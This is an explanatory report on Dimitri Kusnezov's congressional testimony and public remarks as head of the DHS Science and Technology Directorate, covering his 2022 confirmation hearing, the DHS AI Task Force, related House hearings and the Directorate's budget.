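# Dimitri Kusnezov's Testimony to Congress on AI and Homeland Security Science, 2022–2025

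## The office, its holder and the record of testimony

Dimitri Kusnezov is an American theoretical physicist who headed the Science and Technology Directorate of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from September 2022 to January 2025. He had previously led the Department of Energy's work on artificial intelligence. Generative AI reached the general public during his tenure at DHS, and congressional committees held many hearings on it, but his own testimony on AI is hard to find. A search covering 2022 to January 2025 found only one appearance before a congressional committee, on February 3, 2022, when he spoke as a nominee seven months before the Senate confirmed him.

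### What the Directorate does

DHS includes agencies with very different jobs, among them Customs and Border Protection, the Transportation Security Administration, the Coast Guard and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The Directorate, which dates from 2003, does research, development and testing for these agencies and for first responders such as police and fire departments. NTSA's *HON Dimitri Kusnezov, Ph.D*, a biography that a trade association for training and simulation published while Kusnezov was in office, describes the job as identifying operational gaps (tasks that an agency cannot do well with the tools it has), working out what technology could do about them and delivering something that makes the country safer.

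In *Testimony of Reginald Brothers*, Reginald Brothers (2016), who ran the Directorate under President Obama, told a Senate subcommittee that this work is awkward because the same technology helps both the people who protect the country and the people who mean it harm. He was speaking of technology in general, but the remark fits AI well. The Directorate can help an agency obtain software that searches X-ray images of luggage for weapons, and it can study what an attacker might do with AI. It also has to ask how someone might fool the luggage software, for instance by packing a bag so that a gun no longer looks like one. "Adversarial AI" can mean either the hostile use of AI or an attack on an AI system, and the two require different research.

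Much of the work is test and evaluation, which means checking whether a technology works as claimed, and how it fails, before or during use. For the luggage software, a tester would count the weapons it misses and the harmless bags it stops, then look for conditions that raise either number.

The Under Secretary for Science and Technology, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, heads the Directorate and so decides what it studies, develops and tests. The Under Secretary is also science adviser to the Secretary of Homeland Security. In an interview for *On Point*, from the defense communications association AFCEA, Kusnezov described the adviser's role as thinking about long-term preparedness and asking "tough questions about where the world is going". The Under Secretary's authority is limited because the agencies run their own operations and Congress sets the Directorate's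 funding.

No Senate-confirmed official held the post for more than five years before Kusnezov. The White House's *Nominations Sent to the Senate* (2021) still listed him as replacing Brothers, who had resigned. William Bryan had run the Directorate in an acting capacity for four years. Kathryn Coulter Mitchell, previously its chief of staff, took over from Bryan in May 2021, according to Defense Daily's *Biden Nominates DoE Artificial Intelligence Official To Run DHS S&T*.

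### From nuclear physics to AI

Kusnezov earned a doctorate in theoretical nuclear physics at Princeton and taught at Yale for a decade. In late 2001 he joined the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. There he directed Advanced Simulation and Computing, a program that models the weapons on supercomputers because the United States no longer explodes them in tests. The White House's *President Biden Announces Additional Nominees* (2021) credits him with meeting the department's ten-year goal of a 100-teraflop machine, which performs 100 trillion calculations a second. He was later the agency's chief scientist. Weapons simulation raises a problem that also arises in testing AI, which is how far to trust a computer's answer when a full-scale trial isn't feasible.

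Kusnezov began working mainly on AI in early 2019, when he became Deputy Under Secretary for Artificial Intelligence and Technology at the Energy Department. The White House described his job as bringing AI into the department's missions, business and operations, which included creating a new AI office. Going by that description, his experience was more in getting a large agency to adopt AI than in studying its dangers.

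It is unclear exactly when that job ended. Bielby's *Senate Confirms Dimitri Kusnezov as DHS Under Secretary for Science and Technology* describes him as still in the post at confirmation. But the White House had already referred to it in the past tense in November 2021, when Defense Daily reported that he was working on international AI partnerships. Either way, he came to DHS with more hands-on experience of government AI programs than most nominees to a general science post.

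President Biden announced his choice of Kusnezov on November 17, 2021, and the Senate received the nomination on December 6. After the February hearing, Defense Daily reported, the committee voted 10 to 1 to send the nomination to the full Senate, with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, casting the only vote against it. The Senate confirmed Kusnezov on September 8, 2022. From April 2023 he co-chaired the department's AI Task Force with Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer.

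Kusnezov's departure is usually dated to January 20, 2025, the day the Biden administration ended. NTI's *Dimitri Kusnezov, PhD*, a biography from the nonprofit where he later worked on nuclear and biological risks, gives January 10. In *Recognizing Dr. Dimitri Kusnezov*, a one-minute speech on the House floor on January 9, Representative Morgan Luttrell (2025) described him as retiring after 23 years of service. The speech fits the earlier date slightly better but does not settle which is correct.

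### How Congress questions an Under Secretary

A budget hearing on February 25, 2004 shows the ordinary procedure. Charles McQueary, the first Under Secretary, filed a prepared statement, which is the written text a witness submits to a committee, and gave an oral statement. Members could then question him aloud. Three representatives also submitted questions for the record, which members send in writing after a hearing and the committee prints with the answers. The published volume, the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Science, and Research and Development's *Homeland Security Science and Technology Budget Hearing for Fiscal Year 2005* (2004), has the oral statement on page 5, the prepared statement on page 8 and the first of the written questions on page 61.

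These texts differ in how much they reveal about what an official thought. A prepared statement contains what the department wants to say. Members can follow up immediately on a vague reply only during oral questioning, and each has only a few minutes. Written answers are usually more careful and detailed, because the witness has time and a staff to draft them. Written questions also let a chairman pursue matters the hearing left open. After a hearing on AI security in December 2023, Andrew Garbarino, the subcommittee's chairman, sent written questions to four witnesses, according to the contents list of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

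The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (the Senate homeland security committee) examines the President's nominees for senior DHS posts. Before the hearing, a nominee also answers written questions on policy and management. These pre-hearing questions cover the whole office, so a nominee may have to take a position on subjects that no senator raises at the hearing.

Congress also separates oversight of DHS from its funding. In the House, oversight falls mainly to the Committee on Homeland Security. The House rules, reprinted in the committee's *Legislative and Oversight Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security, 117th Congress* (2022), explicitly give it authority over the department's research and development. They also require it to review continually how well the laws in its field work and whether Congress should continue, change or end the programs under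 them. The Senate homeland security committee does similar work and also examines nominees.

The rules exempt only one House committee, Appropriations, from that duty of continual review. The House and Senate appropriations committees each have a homeland security subcommittee that drafts the yearly bill funding DHS and can attach instructions on how to spend the money.

Hearings before the two kinds of committee overlap, because both consider the budget request, the President's yearly proposal for an agency's money and staff. In 2003, McQueary appeared as sole witness before the House and Senate appropriations subcommittees the day after he took the oath, AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported in its science policy news. A year later he testified to a House authorizing committee, which writes the laws under which programs operate, and to the Senate appropriations subcommittee within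 two weeks, according to AIP (2004). Brothers appeared before the Senate appropriations subcommittee in April 2016. Bryan, while acting head, presented a request of $582.1 million to a subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security on April 30, 2019, according to *Testimony of William Bryan* (Bryan, 2019).

Heads of the Directorate under three presidents explained its work or its budget to Congress in person. It is therefore reasonable to look for similar testimony from Kusnezov in the spring of 2023 and of 2024, when Congress was considering his own budget requests, but none has been found.

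### Appearances, 2022 to January 2025

The list of appearances by Kusnezov has one entry:

- **February 3, 2022.** Senate homeland security committee. Confirmation hearing on his nomination as Under Secretary for Science and Technology.

Kusnezov shared the session with two other DHS nominees, William Valdez for management and Kenneth Wainstein for intelligence and analysis. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations of William J. Valdez to be Under Secretary for Management* (2022) lists Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, as chairman and Rob Portman of Ohio as the senior Republican. The printed hearing, the committee's *Nominations of William J. Valdez, Dimitri Kusnezov, and Hon. Kenneth L. Wainstein* (2022), runs to 246 pages, far more than one morning's talk would fill, so written material probably makes up most of it.

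The search may have missed other testimony by Kusnezov. The evidence that he gave none is strongest for the last months of 2022. The House Committee on Homeland Security prints an alphabetical list of its witnesses at the end of each two-year Congress, and he is not on the list for 2021 and 2022, where the K entries end with Christopher Krebs. But that list covers only one committee and less than four months of his term. He may have testified in 2023 or 2024, or before another committee. Officials also brief members and their staff in private, and those meetings leave no public transcript.

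Congress heard from other witnesses at several hearings where Kusnezov might have been expected to appear. Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, presented the department's budget request to the House committee in April 2022, before Kusnezov took office. That June, witnesses at a subcommittee hearing on the security risks of emerging technologies included a Mastercard executive and a Georgetown University researcher.

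The pattern continued after Kusnezov's confirmation. Hysen spoke for DHS at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on September 14, 2023, beside the White House science director and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. A chief information officer is a natural choice for a hearing on how agencies use AI, so Kusnezov's absence does not necessarily mean that he declined to appear. Hysen's answers are evidence of the department's position, but they are not Kusnezov's testimony, even though the two men chaired the same task force. In May 2024 the House Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing on AI in homeland security and took testimony from companies (*Private Sector Stakeholders Provide Insights on Future of AI*, 2024).

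Some public remarks are easy to mistake for testimony. NTSA advertised Kusnezov as keynote speaker at the Congressional M&S (modeling and simulation) Leadership Summit 2024, but that was a conference, not a committee hearing. The Congressional Record includes a tribute in which Luttrell praised Kusnezov for "pushing the boundaries" of AI, quantum computing and cybersecurity. Luttrell sat on the House Committee on Homeland Security, according to the membership list in its *Legislative and Oversight Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security, 118th Congress* (2025), but the tribute was his own statement, and Kusnezov answered no questions that day.

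The one known hearing took place in February 2022, which also limited what it could cover. Kusnezov had no record at DHS to defend and no test results from the Directorate to report. He could describe his work at the Energy Department and his plans. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost ten months later, and DHS set up its AI Task Force in April 2023.

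## The Senate confirmation hearing of February 2022

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee listed the hearing for 10:15 a.m. in the Dirksen Senate Office Building, with a video link. Three nominees appeared together, so each senator had to divide a few minutes of questioning among science, management and intelligence.

This account is based on Portman's opening statement, Kusnezov's prepared statement and a transcript of Portman's questions that his office released the same day. The full record is in the committee's printed hearing, S. Hrg. 117-517.

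### Portman's opening statement

Portman, a co-founder of the Senate AI Caucus, named deepfakes and drones as threats in his opening statement. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to show someone doing or saying something they didn't. During a hurricane, a forged video of an emergency official could send people toward the flood. DHS worries about drones because a cheap one can carry drugs over a border or a small bomb over a crowd.

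Portman also raised the Directorate's choice of investments. Work on deepfakes, which needs software that can recognize a forgery or trace a video's source, has little in common with work on stopping drones, which needs sensors and a safe way to bring them down. Money spent on one cannot be spent on the other, and the Under Secretary has a large say in how it is divided.

His other concern was keeping China from obtaining American research, which he raised again when he questioned Kusnezov. Of the subjects in his opening statement, only deepfakes necessarily involve AI, and they are adversarial AI in the sense that they are AI put to hostile use.

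### Kusnezov's prepared statement

Kusnezov wrote about science and technology in general in his prepared statement. He did not mention AI, which is a little surprising given his AI work at the Energy Department. His claims can be applied to AI, but the applications below are this report's inferences.

Kusnezov wrote that science and technology are distinct and that neither always leads the other. Sometimes scientists discover a principle and engineers then build something with it, but the engineering can also come first. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before physicists worked out the laws of heat that govern them. Much of modern AI also developed this way. Engineers found by trial that larger neural networks with more training data recognized images better, and theorists looked for the reasons afterwards. In Kusnezov's view, the Directorate shouldn't wait for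 a complete theory before trying such a network on luggage images, and it shouldn't assume that a theoretical advance will soon give an airport something to use.

A related claim, and the one most relevant to AI, was that some technologies are useful before anyone understands them. Nobody can work out a neural network's rule for what counts as a gun by reading the millions of numbers inside it, but a tester can run the network on thousands of bags and count its mistakes. Testing then has to provide some of the confidence that understanding provides elsewhere, as when an engineer calculates what load a bridge will bear before any truck crosses it. The tester knows mainly how the luggage software performed on the test bags, and a smuggler will try to pack one unlike any of them. The claim could therefore support quick adoption of AI or a bigger testing program, and it does not settle how much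 testing is enough.

Kusnezov also wrote that the Directorate must balance near-term and long-term needs. A screening agency may want better detection software within the year. Research on how attackers might use AI five years from now is easier to postpone, because no agency has that problem yet. An Under Secretary who takes the long term seriously has to protect some money for it. But almost any division of the budget could be described as a balance.

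He expected private partners to share the risk of early development and help put the results into use. A company that puts its own money into a prototype bears part of the loss if the prototype fails. If it works, the company can manufacture, sell and maintain it, which a government research office is poorly placed to do. The case for partners is strong in AI, since private companies build most of the leading systems. But the Directorate may depend on a vendor for access to the software and the data behind it, and the vendor wants the product to pass, which is a reason to have someone else run the tests. Partnerships also add to Portman's concern about China, because research can leak from any company or university that shares in it.

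Finally, Kusnezov warned that no technology is a "silver bullet" and that vigilance therefore matters most. Vigilance against deepfakes would mean not relying on detection software alone, because forgers can test their work against a detector and adjust it until it passes. An emergency agency would also need people to check an alarming video with its supposed source. For the department's own AI, vigilance would mean continuing to measure errors after a system goes into use, since the bags, travelers or attackers may have changed.

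These positions are sensible, and the point about usefulness before understanding is more interesting than what nominees usually need to say, but they are very general. Kusnezov did not tie them to any AI project, testing standard or sum of money, so a senator could hardly have used the statement later to argue that he had broken a promise on AI.

### Portman's questions about China and research

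Portman first questioned Wainstein, the intelligence nominee. As a lawyer in private practice, Wainstein had spent 2.8 hours on a memo for the China National Offshore Oil Corporation, a state-owned company. Portman asked about this work at some length, and then about Chinese efforts to steal American technology. He was already discussing research security, the protection of research from theft or improper transfer abroad, when he turned to Kusnezov.

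Portman told Kusnezov that the Directorate would give colleges and universities around $15 million in grants each year, and asked whether it was important to secure those grants against Chinese espionage. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's press release *At Hearing, Portman Stresses Need to Hold China Accountable for Rampant Theft* includes a transcript of the exchange.

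The question grew out of a year-long investigation that Portman had led with Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The investigation examined China's talent recruitment programs, which since the late 1990s had recruited scientists in the United States to transfer research funded by American taxpayers. The two senators concluded that federal agencies had done little to stop this. Portman responded with the Safeguarding American Innovation Act, which was meant to make agencies protect the research they fund. The Senate had passed it in 2021 as part of a larger competitiveness bill, but the House version left it out, and Portman was trying to get it into the final text.

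Kusnezov told Portman that the question was "important and pressing". He said that science "thrives by being global" and that innovation happens through international work, but that countries such as China were using some American facilities for work that filled gaps in their knowledge. He also mentioned data, the theft of intellectual property and technology more generally.

Kusnezov's example differs from Portman's. A talent program works through a scientist who takes research to China, and an agency can try to catch it by requiring applicants to disclose foreign money and appointments. A visiting researcher at an American facility may have disclosed everything and broken no rule, yet still learn something that helps a foreign military. This problem is harder because the agency has to judge the research itself. Kusnezov described how the Energy Department did this: intelligence and counterintelligence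 staff, some of them based at its laboratories, met with researchers to review the work. He thought the department had an advantage because it had all these people "under one roof" and funded enough science to take a broad view.

It is less clear how this would work at DHS. A university that receives a Directorate grant lacks the intelligence staff that a federal laboratory can have, and its researchers may take money from several agencies at once. Kusnezov seems to have recognized at least part of the difficulty. He offered to work with the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which Wainstein was nominated to lead, and argued that a single department could not do the job without talking to the other agencies that fund research.

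Portman's own figures support Kusnezov's argument for cooperation. The senator put federal research grants at $150 billion in total, which makes the Directorate's $15 million one ten-thousandth of the whole. If the Directorate alone had tightened its rules, a scientist in a Chinese talent program could have applied almost anywhere else. But the argument also moved the discussion away from what Kusnezov would do with the grants he controlled.

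Kusnezov made few commitments on protecting sensitive research. He agreed that the problem mattered, promised a "broader approach" that drew in other agencies, and said he would be happy to work with the intelligence office. The last offer was more concrete, because Wainstein had told Portman moments earlier that the office already had an operation on the economic threat from China. Kusnezov did not propose a disclosure rule or a review of existing grants, and he set no date. He also did not say how he would decide when research was too sensitive to share, which is the difficult part of the conflict he had described.

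Portman then asked whether Kusnezov had looked at the Safeguarding American Innovation Act. "No, sir, I have not yet," Kusnezov replied. The answer was straightforward, but it showed a gap in his preparation, because the bill had come out of the committee considering his nomination and Portman was its chief advocate. Portman asked him to read the bill and give his view, and promised follow-up questions.

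Portman's office gave a more favorable impression in the introduction to its press release, writing that the nominees "acknowledged the importance of the legislation". In the transcript below it, Kusnezov acknowledges the importance of the problem but says he has not read the bill, and Wainstein and Valdez do not discuss the bill. One of them may have endorsed it at another point in the hearing, but Kusnezov's answers to Portman are not enough to count him as a supporter.

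Portman finally asked whether Kusnezov had ever worked directly with Chinese entities or received a grant or other compensation from the Chinese government, and Kusnezov answered no. He then agreed "absolutely" that the country needed to protect its research. His denial was the most definite answer he gave Portman, though it concerned his past rather than his plans for the Directorate.

Neither man mentioned AI, but the exchange matters for AI research because a grant to a university computer science department would raise the same issue, perhaps more seriously. A researcher can copy a dataset or a trained model in minutes and leave the original in place. Kusnezov's reference to data is relevant here, but he was speaking about research in general, and his answer is hard to read as a policy on AI.

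### Technology questions that went to Valdez

Portman ended his time by asking Valdez, the management nominee, about technology at the border. He had recently visited Nogales, Arizona, where Border Patrol agents told him they needed more and better equipment to scan incoming vehicles for drugs. He listed purchases that were behind schedule, including surveillance towers, a system for detecting tunnels and a biometric system for recording travelers who enter and leave the country by land. Biometric systems identify people by physical features such as faces or fingerprints.

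The Directorate's work relates to all of this equipment, and matching faces is a common use of AI. But Portman treated the delays as a management problem and asked how Valdez would deliver the programs sooner. Valdez replied that such projects usually go wrong because the technical requirements have changed, the mission has grown, or conditions in the field are different. He promised to look for the causes in each case.

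Portman did not ask Kusnezov about testing, or about the Directorate's staff or budget, during this turn. He could have asked whether the equipment in the same programs worked. The biometric system, for instance, might fail to match a traveler with the right record, or match the traveler with someone else's, and an Under Secretary could reasonably have an opinion about how many such errors to accept before buying the system.

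### The written questions

Portman said he had "a lot more questions", but he ran out of time and told the nominees he would submit them for the record. He had already promised to follow up with Kusnezov on the innovation bill. Any answers would be in the written record, along with Kusnezov's pre-hearing answers about the office he was nominated to lead.

The written part of a hearing record can be much longer than the nominee's prepared statement. In the U.S. Senate (2025) volume for Pedro Allende, a later nominee for the same post, the prepared statement takes up two pages and the biographical and professional information takes up 28, followed by his answers to pre-hearing questions. If the volume for Kusnezov has a similar layout, those answers are the most likely place to find him discussing AI, testing, staff or money in any detail before he took office.

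Portman did not vote against Kusnezov in committee, whatever he asked in writing. The committee was more divided over President Biden's two nominees to lead the Office of Management and Budget, whom it advanced 8 to 3, Defense Daily reported.

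## What Congress heard about AI research and threats, 2022 to January 2025

Kusnezov is not known to have testified while in office, so during his term Congress heard about AI at DHS mainly from Hysen and technology companies. A later Under Secretary, Pedro Allende, testified at an oversight hearing in January 2026, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI* (2026).

### The AI Task Force

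On April 20, 2023, Mayorkas sent Kusnezov a memorandum ordering the creation of an AI Task Force, and announced the task force the next day at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank. It was the first task force devoted to AI that DHS had announced, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Chief Sets AI Task Force to Evaluate Repercussions*. Mayorkas asked Kusnezov, the head of research, and Hysen, the official responsible for the department's computer systems, to chair it together.

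The memorandum gave the group four tasks. One was to use AI to protect supply chains and trade. Another was to look for better ways to detect fentanyl shipments, intercept the chemicals used to make the drug and find the networks that sell it. A third was to add AI to the forensic tools that investigators use to find sexually abused children and their abusers. The last was to work with government, industry and universities to assess how AI affects the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Only the infrastructure task concerned AI as a possible danger, while the others applied AI to work that DHS already did.

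Mayorkas gave the task force one year, with a possible extension. According to FEDagent's *DHS Launches Artificial Intelligence Task Force, New Efforts on China Security*, a plan with milestones was due within 45 days, followed by a progress report every 60 days. MeriTalk puts the deadline for the plan at 60 days. On FEDagent's timetable, the plan was due in early June and the first progress report in early August.

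Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, welcomed the announcement the same day. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Statement on DHS Establishment of AI Task Force* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2023), she called the pace of AI development "incredible" and wrote that it was helping national security while changing the threats the country faced.

Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican who chaired a House Oversight subcommittee on technology, was less satisfied. In a May 15 letter (House Oversight Committee, 2023), she told Mayorkas that she wanted the task force to succeed but that his memorandum did not contain the words "border security" or "illegal immigration". Her criticism was only partly fair, since fentanyl and cargo both cross borders, but none of the four tasks dealt with her main concern, people who enter the country illegally. Mace also thought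 the task force would add to a scattered set of federal AI policies. She requested a staff briefing by May 25 but did not ask about research or attacks that use AI.

Mace mentioned the letter again on June 22, at her subcommittee's hearing on security technology. The witnesses were representatives of three companies and a researcher from RAND, a policy research organization. Ryan Rawding of the travel technology company Pangiam described a phone app his company had developed with Customs and Border Protection. A Border Patrol agent photographs a migrant, and the app compares the face with photographs from earlier encounters. More than 13,000 agents had used it to enroll over 750,000 migrants, Rawding said in the House Oversight Committee's *Using Cutting-Edge Technologies to Keep America Safe* (2023). He gave no error rate in his opening statement, although a false match could attach someone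 else's record to a migrant.

### Hysen's testimony of September 2023

Hysen testified to the same subcommittee on September 14, 2023, the day Mayorkas named him the department's first chief AI officer. His prepared statement, *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (Hysen, 2023), gave several examples of AI in use.

The first was a car at San Ysidro, a border crossing in San Diego. More than 40,000 passenger vehicles enter the country there each day, and officers have less than a minute to assess each one. A machine learning model, which looks for patterns in past data, took under 1.4 seconds to flag something suspicious in the car's crossing history. An officer sent the car for a closer inspection, and searchers found more than 75 kilograms of drugs in its rear panels and gas tank. Hysen wrote that referrals from such models had led to 240 seizures so far that year.

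That figure is hard to interpret because Hysen did not say how many innocent drivers the models flagged or how many smugglers they missed. The models were very good if officers made the 240 seizures from 1,000 alerts, but they wasted a great deal of time if it took a million.

He also described Operation Renewed Hope, in which the department's criminal investigators identified 311 previously unknown victims of child sexual exploitation. Software had enhanced older images, giving investigators new leads in cold cases. At airports in Detroit and Atlanta, some passengers could check a bag and pass through security by having a camera match their face to a passport or visa photograph. They could show an officer their documents instead. The Border Patrol had more than 200 surveillance towers that used AI to pick out possible threats for agents to judge, and the Transportation Security Administration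 was evaluating software meant to find threats in scanned bags.

In the prepared statement, the task force is the sponsor of generative AI pilot projects that would help employees understand department policies, research complex topics and draft routine documents. These pilots were not among the four tasks in Mayorkas's memorandum and were closer to Hysen's usual work than to Kusnezov's.

Hysen promised that DHS would test its AI for effectiveness and bias, protect privacy and civil rights, and explain its systems to the public as far as possible. Mayorkas had already signed a general policy on buying and using AI in August, and Hysen told members that the department had issued new restrictions on facial recognition that week. DHS had also published a list of 41 uses of AI. Mace, citing a Stanford University paper, said that agencies had left important uses off such lists and gave a DHS facial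 recognition program as an example. The paper was from the previous December, so DHS may have corrected its list by the hearing.

The promises about testing were the hardest to judge. Hysen wrote that the airport face-matching software was "thoroughly tested", but he gave no results and did not say who did the testing. Arati Prabhakar, the White House science director, told the subcommittee that everyone wanted AI systems to be safe and effective, but that "nobody actually really quite knows how to do that". Craig Martell, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that every model will sometimes be wrong and that people must be able to correct it.

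Test and evaluation is one of the Directorate's main jobs, so this was the obvious place to explain what it did. Hysen mentioned the Directorate in his prepared statement only to identify Kusnezov as his co-chair on the task force. In his oral statement, he gave Kusnezov's title but not his name. He did not describe any research or testing by the Directorate in either statement.

Members did not press him to elaborate. The hearing lasted 99 minutes, including a break for votes, according to the transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), and Mace directed her own questions to Prabhakar. Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, asked Hysen whether more capable AI would make it easier for criminals to commit crimes such as child exploitation. Hysen said the department was "absolutely" concerned and cited Operation Renewed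 Hope as a case of AI helping law enforcement.

Langworthy then asked what DHS was doing about foreign adversaries who might use AI in cyberattacks on critical American systems. Hysen replied that Mayorkas had told the task force to study how AI could help secure critical infrastructure. He added that the department and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were working on ways to help the operators of that infrastructure use AI safely and defend themselves. Hysen said who was responsible, but not what they had learned or built. Langworthy could have asked for the plan and the first progress report, which should both have been finished by then, but he said "Very good" and yielded back his time.

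Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican with a background in law enforcement, worried that AI might dull officers' instincts, much as satellite navigation has left many people unable to read a map. Hysen answered that AI only supported decisions and that officers remained responsible for them. He thought paperwork did more to dull officers' focus, and that AI could reduce the paperwork. Higgins was pleased with the reply, but it didn't address the risk he had raised, because officers can be formally responsible for decisions and still get into the habit of accepting the model's suggestions.

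No member asked about the Directorate. Members later sent written questions to Prabhakar and Martell, but the hearing's document index lists none for Hysen. Hysen appeared before the House Committee on Homeland Security in June 2024 with both his titles, but that hearing was about the shortage of cybersecurity workers (Hysen, 2024, *Finding 500,000*).

### The House homeland security hearings

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 that gave DHS and CISA tasks with deadlines. A subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing on these tasks that December, and the full committee held a hearing on AI in May 2024. Nobody from DHS testified at either hearing.

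The December witnesses came from four companies: Protect AI, IBM Consulting, Hitachi Vantara and SentinelOne. Garbarino opened by saying that the order's effectiveness would depend on how well the department carried it out. He wanted the witnesses to help the subcommittee work out what to ask DHS and CISA. He also argued that AI is fundamentally software, so CISA should add it to existing security programs instead of inventing separate ones.

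Eric Swalwell of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, brought up deepfakes, which had also worried Portman at Kusnezov's confirmation hearing. Swalwell said they had become cheaper and more convincing, and that a foreign adversary could use them to impersonate public figures, move markets or change the outcome of an election. He wanted investment in technology to help the public recognize them. He called watermarking, which puts a detectable mark in AI-made content, "a good start" but not enough. This was close to a request for research, but he directed his remarks about the department's role to CISA, as Garbarino had.

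Three of the four witnesses in May 2024 also came from companies, namely Gecko Robotics, Palo Alto Networks and iProov. The fourth, Jake Laperruque, worked on surveillance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that defends civil liberties. Mark Green, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security, quoted a DHS threat assessment for 2024 in his opening statement, printed in the committee's *Advancing Innovation (AI)* (2025). The department had warned that hostile hackers were testing malware developed with AI, which might lead to larger and faster attacks on targets such as pipelines and railways. Green called this "extremely concerning". No DHS witness testified, so members could not ask how strong the department's evidence was or what its researchers were doing in response.

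Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the senior Democrat, told the same hearing that many existing cybersecurity principles would work for AI but that the government also had to find the weaknesses unique to AI. His view fits the Directorate's work better than Garbarino's view does. Ordinary security can stop an intruder from breaking into the computer that runs a luggage scanner, but only tests of the software itself will show whether it will miss a disguised gun. Thompson also wanted the government to test its AI repeatedly for bias.

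### What Kusnezov said in public

Kusnezov talked about AI threats in a speech to an industry audience and in interviews with trade journalists. These remarks were not testimony, and no legislator was there to ask follow-up questions.

In an April 2023 keynote at an online forum for government contractors, Kusnezov said that the "adversarial side of AI", meaning its hostile use, needed more of the department's attention. His examples were deepfakes and the related difficulty of proving who someone is. He added that he was "trying to get my head around that this year", according to GovCon Wire's *DHS’ Dimitri Kusnezov Shares Vision for AI, Quantum & Other Tech Developments*. This admission by the department's science adviser suggests that the Directorate's thinking about these threats was still at an early stage.

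He was also interested in how the department could use AI. He said the Transportation Security Administration took five million images a day, and he wondered whether a model trained on such a large collection could find signs of risk that a smaller collection would not reveal, but he did not announce a project. He also remarked that AI has working technology without an underlying theory, while quantum computing has the theory without fully working machines. Here he himself applied to AI the claim in his prepared Senate statement that some technologies are useful before anyone understands them.

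His most specific warning in the speech concerned critical infrastructure. He said that as water and power systems become more automated, their parts will exchange instructions through embedded code "that we'll never be aware of" (Defense One, *DHS Is Trying to Predict How AI Will Be Used for Harm*). Operators can't test or repair code they don't know exists, or notice that an attacker has changed it. Kusnezov wanted technical standards in the United States and abroad to prepare for such attacks.

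The DHS threat assessment that Green quoted at the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing in May 2024 supports part of this warning. It also named critical infrastructure as a target, but it described attackers who had only begun to test AI-developed malware. The lines Green quoted do not mention hidden code, the other half of the warning.

Kusnezov raised the same concern more broadly in his undated interview with AFCEA. He said better networks, cheap sensors and smarter devices could together open gaps in an organization's systems, and he mentioned adversarial AI in that connection. HSToday, a homeland security news outlet, interpreted this to mean that hostile AI could exploit the gaps. He also said that cheap tools and global connections let people with little money create disruptive surprises.

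Kusnezov did not think he could predict which of these dangers would arrive. He told AFCEA that he would rather prepare for the uncertainties of several possible futures than define one, and in the April speech he said, "I can't forecast what'll happen." He told Federal News Network that the Directorate had to improve current operations while asking whether the department's approach would still work as the world changed.

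The case for this view is good in a field that moves as fast as AI, where a research office that bets on one forecast may spend years on the wrong problem. Garbarino made a similar point in December 2023, when he said that nobody could identify every future use of AI, so CISA's guidance should stay flexible. But research money is limited, and an office that prepares for many futures still has to choose which ones to leave out. Congress also can't easily tell whether such an office is succeeding, because almost any project could help in some possible future. Kusnezov told the April audience that he wanted systems and contracts that could adapt to change, but he did not explain how he would choose among the threats or measure whether the department was ready for them.

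## Money, staff and testing capacity, from Kusnezov's term to 2026

None of the published hearing lists found for Kusnezov's term shows him testifying about the Directorate's budget. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Legislative and Oversight Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security* (2025) lists the witnesses the committee heard from January 2023 to January 2025 and does not include Kusnezov. Mayorkas presented the department's budget request to the committee in April 2023 and April 2024. David Pekoske, who ran the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), had a separate budget hearing each year.

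The appropriations committees did much the same. *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations for 2025* (House Committee on Appropriations) has separate sessions on six agencies, including the TSA and the Coast Guard, but none on the Directorate. The first volume for the year before, *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations for 2024* (House Committee on Appropriations, 2023), covers CISA, the TSA and the department as a whole. In the Senate, Mayorkas made the case for the entire department in *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Request for the Department of Homeland Security* (2023). *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2025* (Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2024) lists a single hearing, again on the whole department.

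Earlier heads of the Directorate had to defend its budget themselves. When Tara O'Toole appeared before the House appropriations subcommittee in March 2011, the chairman noted that it was her second time there (House Committee on Appropriations, 2011). The members who wrote the Directorate's budget apparently never questioned Kusnezov about it at a public hearing of their own, though he may have testified about money to a committee that these lists leave out, such as House Science.

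### What the Directorate asked for and what it got

For fiscal 2025, the Directorate requested $402 million for research and development, according to Biometric Update's *DHS outlines foreseeable biometric agenda, but will it have the funding?* The House passed a bill providing $339 million. Its appropriations committee had cut the Directorate's total request by $91.5 million, so research accounted for about two thirds of that reduction.

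The final amount was lower still. A reposted copy of the department's fiscal 2027 budget document lists the Directorate's research money for 2025 as $310.8 million, almost a quarter less than the Directorate had requested under Kusnezov. Its total budget was about $742 million, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). Congress funded DHS that year through a full-year continuing resolution, a law that broadly keeps agencies at the previous year's level, so the Directorate's total for fiscal 2024 was probably similar.

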